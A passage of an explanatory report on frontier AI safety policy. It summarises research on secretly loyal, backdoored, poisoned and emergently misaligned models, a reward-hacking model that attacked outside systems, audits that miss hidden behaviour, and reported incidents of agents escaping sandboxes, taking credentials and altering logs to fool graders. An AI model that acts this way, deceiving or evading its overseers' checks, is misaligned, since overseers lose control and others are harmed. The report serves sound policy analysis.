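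*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be enough to address loyalties that a developer writes into its published rules, but that hidden loyalties require technical defences.

For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) deliberately retrained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, when a user held extreme views and the act would benefit one particular politician. The models were supposed to behave normally otherwise. This loyalty to the politician appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, but in at most one in 40 conversations with the wrong conditions and one in 100 with a different politician.

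The two researchers then tried to detect the loyalty by talking to the models. Five standard techniques found nothing when the auditor did not know which politician to ask about, even if the auditor knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. Once the auditor knew which politician it was, direct questions revealed the loyalty in 7–17% of attempts.

An auditor could test many possible beneficiaries and compare the results, but testing 100 candidates with 100 possible triggers, at 20 conversations per combination, would take 200,000 conversations. The auditor would also need a normal model for comparison, since some models that hadn't been trained to be loyal still gave loyal-looking answers when auditors pushed them hard enough.

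Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful conversations with ordinary ones and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate a random sample of 100. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, five of the seven conversations that got the highest rating were harmful. When about 3% was harmful, one of three was. That could be enough to start an investigation, although the counts are small and an attacker might hide the loyalty in examples that look innocent.

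Interpretability may help when talking to a model doesn't reveal a hidden behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how simple probes detected a model with a hidden harmful behaviour, even though the examples used to fit the probes contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. It is less clear that probes would detect loyalty to a person, because a model can contain a lot of information about a politician without being loyal to them.

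An outside attacker might plant the loyalty by poisoning training data, a threat that Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) examines. But an insider could also tamper with the monitors. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a hidden weakness into a constitutional classifier. Its proposals therefore include evaluation tools from a separate supplier and strict limits on access to the training process, even for executives.

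#### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong advice in other fields. A version of GPT-4o trained to give bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

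The effect matters for both hazards. A company might cause it by accident, while a malicious customer who can retrain a hosted model might cause it deliberately, using training examples whose errors seem minor enough to pass a check for dangerous content. Wang and colleagues found that subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, so the examples that are hardest to detect may also be the most harmful.

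The team used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's features before and after training. A feature for a "toxic persona" influenced the harmful behaviour most strongly. Strengthening it made an ordinary model misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models and links the features to web texts about villains and domination. One explanation is that the training strengthens a character the model had already learned from earlier training text, though researchers still disagree about the cause.

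Wang and colleagues trained the model on about 200 harmless examples, which eliminated the misalignment they measured. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that training on harmless examples can hide misalignment without removing it. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation. It gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions, but to 25% when they asked it to format its answers like computer code. They also trained models on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless examples, which did not fully remove the misaligned answers to code-like questions.

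A developer therefore needs tests that resemble the suspicious training data, with separate scores for different kinds of misbehaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) retrained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and help with dangerous weapons. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways. A misuse filter might catch a model that explains how to make a weapon but miss one that deceives or flatters its users.

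Flawed rewards can have a similar effect in a company's own training. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, attacked outside systems in simulated hacking tests and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. Yet Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests where misbehaviour would not earn a higher score.

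Output filters can block such a model's bioweapon advice, but they do not remove the cause, so the developer also has to fix the tasks that reward cheating. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal how severely misaligned the models behind its real hacking incidents were. It has since added a hacking test with a faulty setup and no permitted solution, to see whether a model will stop or break the rules.

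## How company policies and laws assign the measures

OpenAI had monitors and filters that might have limited the July attack on Hugging Face, but it did not run them on the test that led to the attack. Company policies and laws can state in advance which measures a developer must use and at what stage.

Company policies came before the laws. Twelve developers have published a safety policy for their most advanced models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies typically name a capability threshold, such as substantial help with a biological attack, and commit the company to certain measures once a model reaches it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such policies have served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. If the companies defined a hazard vaguely, the laws may therefore define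 it vaguely too.

### Google DeepMind's separate rules for each hazard

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets misuse thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks and, provisionally, for manipulation. A model reaches the weapons threshold if the help it gives people with low to medium resources adds to expected harm on a severe scale. Google then builds safeguards such as refusal training, jailbreak detection and user verification, but it requires them only for external deployment. For misuse by its own employees, it relies on existing background checks and access restrictions.

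Google's lowest threshold for misalignment combines stealth with situational awareness, a model's ability to discover and use facts about its own circumstances. A model reaches this threshold when Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" in the absence of further measures. Google then periodically assesses the risk, including from high-risk internal use, and adds measures such as chain-of-thought monitoring if it finds the risk unacceptable.

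Two higher thresholds concern AI research. A model reaches one when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the other when it could replace, at about the same cost, any Google team that works on AI capabilities. Before releasing such a model externally or putting it to high-risk internal use, Google has to reduce the risk with measures such as monitoring, audits and limits on what the model can do. Google also recommends protecting the weights at levels 3 and 4 of RAND's security scale, compared with an enhanced level 2 for dangerous misuse capabilities.

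Google does not require these deployment safeguards for further development of a model, whatever the hazard. Its framework would therefore cover a hacking test like OpenAI's in July only if Google treated the test as high-risk internal deployment rather than as development.

Under the framework, Google also weighs rivals' models differently for each hazard. If another company already offers an equally capable model with few safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little misuse risk, since attackers can use the other model. For misalignment, Google looks at its own model's tendencies instead, which is sensible because a rival's weak safeguards don't make Google's model any safer.

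A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework an improvement on its predecessor but criticises it for relying on Google's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the High level in any of them, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. At the Critical level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

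A threshold for hacking skill can therefore require OpenAI to contain a model that it has no plans to release. For such a model, Google's misuse rules require only that the weights be secured. OpenAI faced this situation in August, when it paused work on its Astra model after finding that the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

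OpenAI's framework deals with loss of control less firmly. It lists long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, self-replication and the undermining of safeguards only as research categories, for which OpenAI is still developing tests. To become a tracked category, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The requirement that a risk be measurable makes misuse risks easier to track, because developers can check whether a model writes a working exploit much more easily than whether it would hide its aims.

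OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said nobody was monitoring the model that escaped in July because the company had underestimated what it could do. Any threshold has this weakness, because a developer that underestimates a model will not apply the measures the threshold should trigger.

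Anthropic had a related problem because it could no longer easily show that a model was below a threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required a written case for any model that could fully automate entry-level AI research. The case had to identify the main misalignment risks and explain how the company had reduced them. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level but said that ruling it out was becoming difficult and uncomfortably subjective. It still published a report on the model's risk of sabotage because it had promised one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

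Later that month Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The 2023 policy had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new version, 3.0, introduced public roadmaps of safety goals and regular risk reports on deployed models. In an April update, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause when the policy does not require it, which is weaker than a commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also separates its recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own roadmap and reports.

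At the end of April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, the power to request external reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

| Policy | Misuse: threshold and measures | Loss of control: threshold and measures | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
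| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Severe added harm from weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation: user safeguards, enhanced level 2 security | Stealth and situational awareness: risk assessments. Faster or automated AI research: monitoring, audits, level 3 or 4 security | Misuse safeguards: no. Misalignment safeguards: high-risk use only |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High biological, chemical or cyber capability: safeguards before deployment | Self-improvement: same levels as misuse. Autonomy and evading safeguards: research only | Safeguards during development at the Critical level |
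| Anthropic, version 3.3 (May 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons: planned safeguards include access controls, classifiers and jailbreak response | AI doubles the pace of AI progress; separate promise of sabotage reports | Sabotage reports cover every frontier model clearly beyond Opus 4.5 |

### Loss of control in three sets of rules

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The framework is a useful guide to how a developer understands its duties, though the wording is OpenAI's rather than the law's.

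The document describes loss of control as risks from "the inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This includes models that evade the controls of their developer or user, and models that, acting on their own, do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This definition is much broader than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*. The agents that took credentials and private code from Hugging Face did not meet the report's definition but could plausibly meet OpenAI's.

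Under the EU code, OpenAI treats loss of control as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It assesses each risk, reduces it to an acceptable level, protects the model's weights, and publishes a summary of how it does so. It also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that justification might fail.

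California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires a developer to publish its protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. OpenAI's document counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that California and New York both define catastrophic risk to cover only harm from a "single incident". That test suits a bioweapon or a large cyberattack, but it fits poorly with an AI system that slowly gains influence or sabotages many experiments a little at a time, because each event may fall below the threshold.

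Both states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, which FPF notes can include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This provision is the clearest recognition in either law that the model itself can be the adversary. But lawyers could argue about whether an agent deceives its developer when it alters records of its commands to fool a scoring program, as some agents did in July.

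OpenAI applies its governance framework to models it has released and "in some cases internally", where a model might circumvent oversight. As in Google's framework, the rules extend to internal use because of the risk of loss of control. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act prescribes a particular sandbox or monitor. Both laws rely mainly on developers to explain their safety practices and report when something goes wrong.

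OpenAI's risk tiers for loss of control show how hard it would be to prescribe more. A model reaches tier 2 if it works at the level of an expert and can reliably evade detection, including by chain-of-thought monitors. Such a model might also hide this ability in a test. As a partial safeguard, OpenAI sometimes treats a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule that out. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

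### When the bills before Congress would act

Three major bills to regulate frontier AI were before the US Congress at the start of December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They differ most in how early the government could step in.

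Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would mainly require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The requirement could be a good check on misuse, since customers cannot abuse an unreleased model. But it would have done little to prevent the July attack, in which most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

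Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to check developers and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original July version allowed the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a company's development work, even before release, but only if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supported the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier. That request is reasonable because an agent may already have left its sandbox by the time anyone can demonstrate that a catastrophe is imminent.

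The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would cover internal use directly. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which closely matches the harm misalignment would cause to others.

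| Rule | At release | During training or internal use |
|---|---|---|
| EU code and SB 53, as OpenAI applies them | Risk assessment and safeguards | In some cases, where a model might circumvent oversight |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval | Not the main point of control |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent checks; government can block dangerous models | July version: suspension of development if a catastrophe is imminent |
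| SAFE AI Act | Government tests and standards | Tests before internal use; limits on capability growth; human oversight |

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, but the power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes similar legislation outlined by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. That legislation would require risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down would not be enough and that Congress should ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

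The state laws could still matter if one of these bills passes, because none of the three would override stronger state rules. In July the sponsors had proposed to replace the state laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Trahan's office expected the FRONTIER Act to bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Such a replacement might have lost some of what the state laws cover. According to FPF's comparison, the June draft on which the bill was based dropped the single-incident test, but its definition of a safety incident also left out models that deceive their developers.

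### What an inspector can test

An inspector can test most misuse measures as a customer, for example by applying with a false document to test an identity check. To test a filter, the inspector can send it forbidden and harmless requests and record how many of each it blocks, as well as how long a jailbreak takes to find. FAR.AI's comparison of leading models put a price on breaking each one, which shows that such tests can produce numbers a regulator could write into a rule.

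Developers hold much of the evidence about loss of control. An inspector would need training records, logs and perhaps the weights, and the developer decides who sees them. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research who spent six days at OpenAI had to exclude the effectiveness of its safeguards from their inquiry. Even an inspector with full access would have to allow for the possibility that the model recognises the inspection and behaves well because of it.

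Regulators would also struggle to agree on a threshold. In November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with a measure called perplexity as part of the basis. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it gave every correct token a probability of 25%, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

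The formula is simple, but the results depend on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens. Pachocki acknowledged that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own models' scores, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from its internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). For the first limit, OpenAI suggested criteria based on whether people can still monitor the model. These criteria are more relevant to loss of control, but people may not notice what a poor monitor misses.

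Some measures against loss of control are still easy to inspect. An official can time how long a developer takes to stop a model in a drill, or simulate an incident and see whether the monitor raises an alarm. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems. Another proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking agents and verifying who built them, which would extend identity checks from customers to software.

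These tests cover what happens after a model misbehaves and provide little evidence about how likely it is to misbehave. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, who will need other evidence to examine.

### Safety cases for training

Engineers in the aerospace, nuclear and automotive industries have long written safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe, for systems they cannot test in every condition. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Morgan, 2026), safety cases have become prominent in frontier developers' policies and in international research agendas. Google's framework requires one before the company deploys a model that has reached a critical threshold for misuse or loss of control. A safety case for misuse can draw on refusal rates and jailbreak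 tests, while one for loss of control has to combine several kinds of weaker evidence.

A talk published by FAR.AI, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes how one team made its safety case. The team identified nine pathways by which a misaligned model might cause harm and made a few dozen small claims about the model's behaviour and the monitoring around it. For each pathway, it then wrote a couple of pages arguing from the evidence that the risk was low.

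The more pathways there are, the stronger each argument has to be. If each of nine arguments had a 1% chance of being wrong, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6%. This calculation leaves out any pathway the team did not think of.

On 28 September 2026, a week after one of its models escaped during training, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that nobody planned.

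The argument has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, the team checks the tasks and the graders for flaws that would reward cheating. It also tracks how often the model recognises a test. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends setting levels of test recognition that would block the run. For containment, the team attacks the sandbox and every service the model could reach. For monitoring, it sets deadlines for answering alerts, and an unanswered priority alert pauses the run automatically.

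卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI plans to review the finished document:

1. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
2. The training team responds.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims.
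5. If someone finds a problem that may invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every affected run.

After a serious incident, researchers would look for the cause by repeating the training with parts of it changed. OpenAI would publish the conclusions and notify affected outsiders as soon as possible.

Safety cases have brought the evidence on loss of control closer to the evidence on misuse than anything else so far. An auditor can check whether the sandbox held, whether the monitor caught planted cases and whether staff answered alerts on time, even though a model's hidden aims cannot be observed. A safety case also makes a failure easier to locate. In September, OpenAI's assumption about network isolation proved wrong while its assumption about monitoring held, so the company knew which part of its argument to repair.

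The weakness is that OpenAI writes the safety case, chooses the dissenter and employs everyone with a veto. The leaders who hold vetoes answer for safety in their performance reviews, but they are also responsible for the company's progress. The guidelines are also voluntary, and at first they covered only reinforcement learning. By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. With so many cases to read, reviewers may begin to approve familiar ones without checking them closely. An outside auditor could help by reading a random sample.

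### Which hazard should come first

One argument for putting misuse first is that attackers already exist. Criminals were using a leading model for largely automated cyberattacks in 2025, while the *International AI Safety Report* concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Misuse rules are also easier to enforce, for the reasons above. President Trump has gone further and called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN.

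People who prioritize loss of control cite the events of the summer. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition accused AI companies of not being fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. It asked for binding government standards and for independent examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

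Altman and Brockman also think people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond human understanding. A society can usually recover from a crime committed with AI, but it might not be able to undo a lasting loss of control. If Altman and Brockman are right, waiting for clear evidence would be a serious mistake.

The disagreement is partly about how well the rules would work, so people who agree about the dangers can still disagree about priorities. Suppose a misuse disaster has a 10% chance of happening and would do one unit of harm, while a loss-of-control disaster has a 2% chance and would do ten units. A rule that halves the chance of the misuse disaster would prevent 0.05 units of harm on average. A rule that cuts the chance of the loss-of-control disaster by a tenth would prevent 0.02. But if the second rule could also halve the risk, through better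 monitoring and containment, it would prevent 0.1 units and should come first.

A strict misuse rule achieves less when it applies to only one developer, because attackers can switch to another provider. A sandbox contains a developer's own model regardless of what other companies do, but it doesn't protect against a rival's model.

Some politicians decline to rank the hazards. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that the priority was catastrophic risk, including both cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue objectives their operators did not intend. It may be more useful to set priorities by stage of development. During training a model has no customers to misuse it, but it may already be able to attack someone, so loss of control should come first. OpenAI now works roughly this way. It relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during research, when it is least sure of a model's alignment,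 and requires safety reviews before employees and then customers start using the model. Misuse becomes urgent at the last review, which is also when a law limited to releases would first apply.
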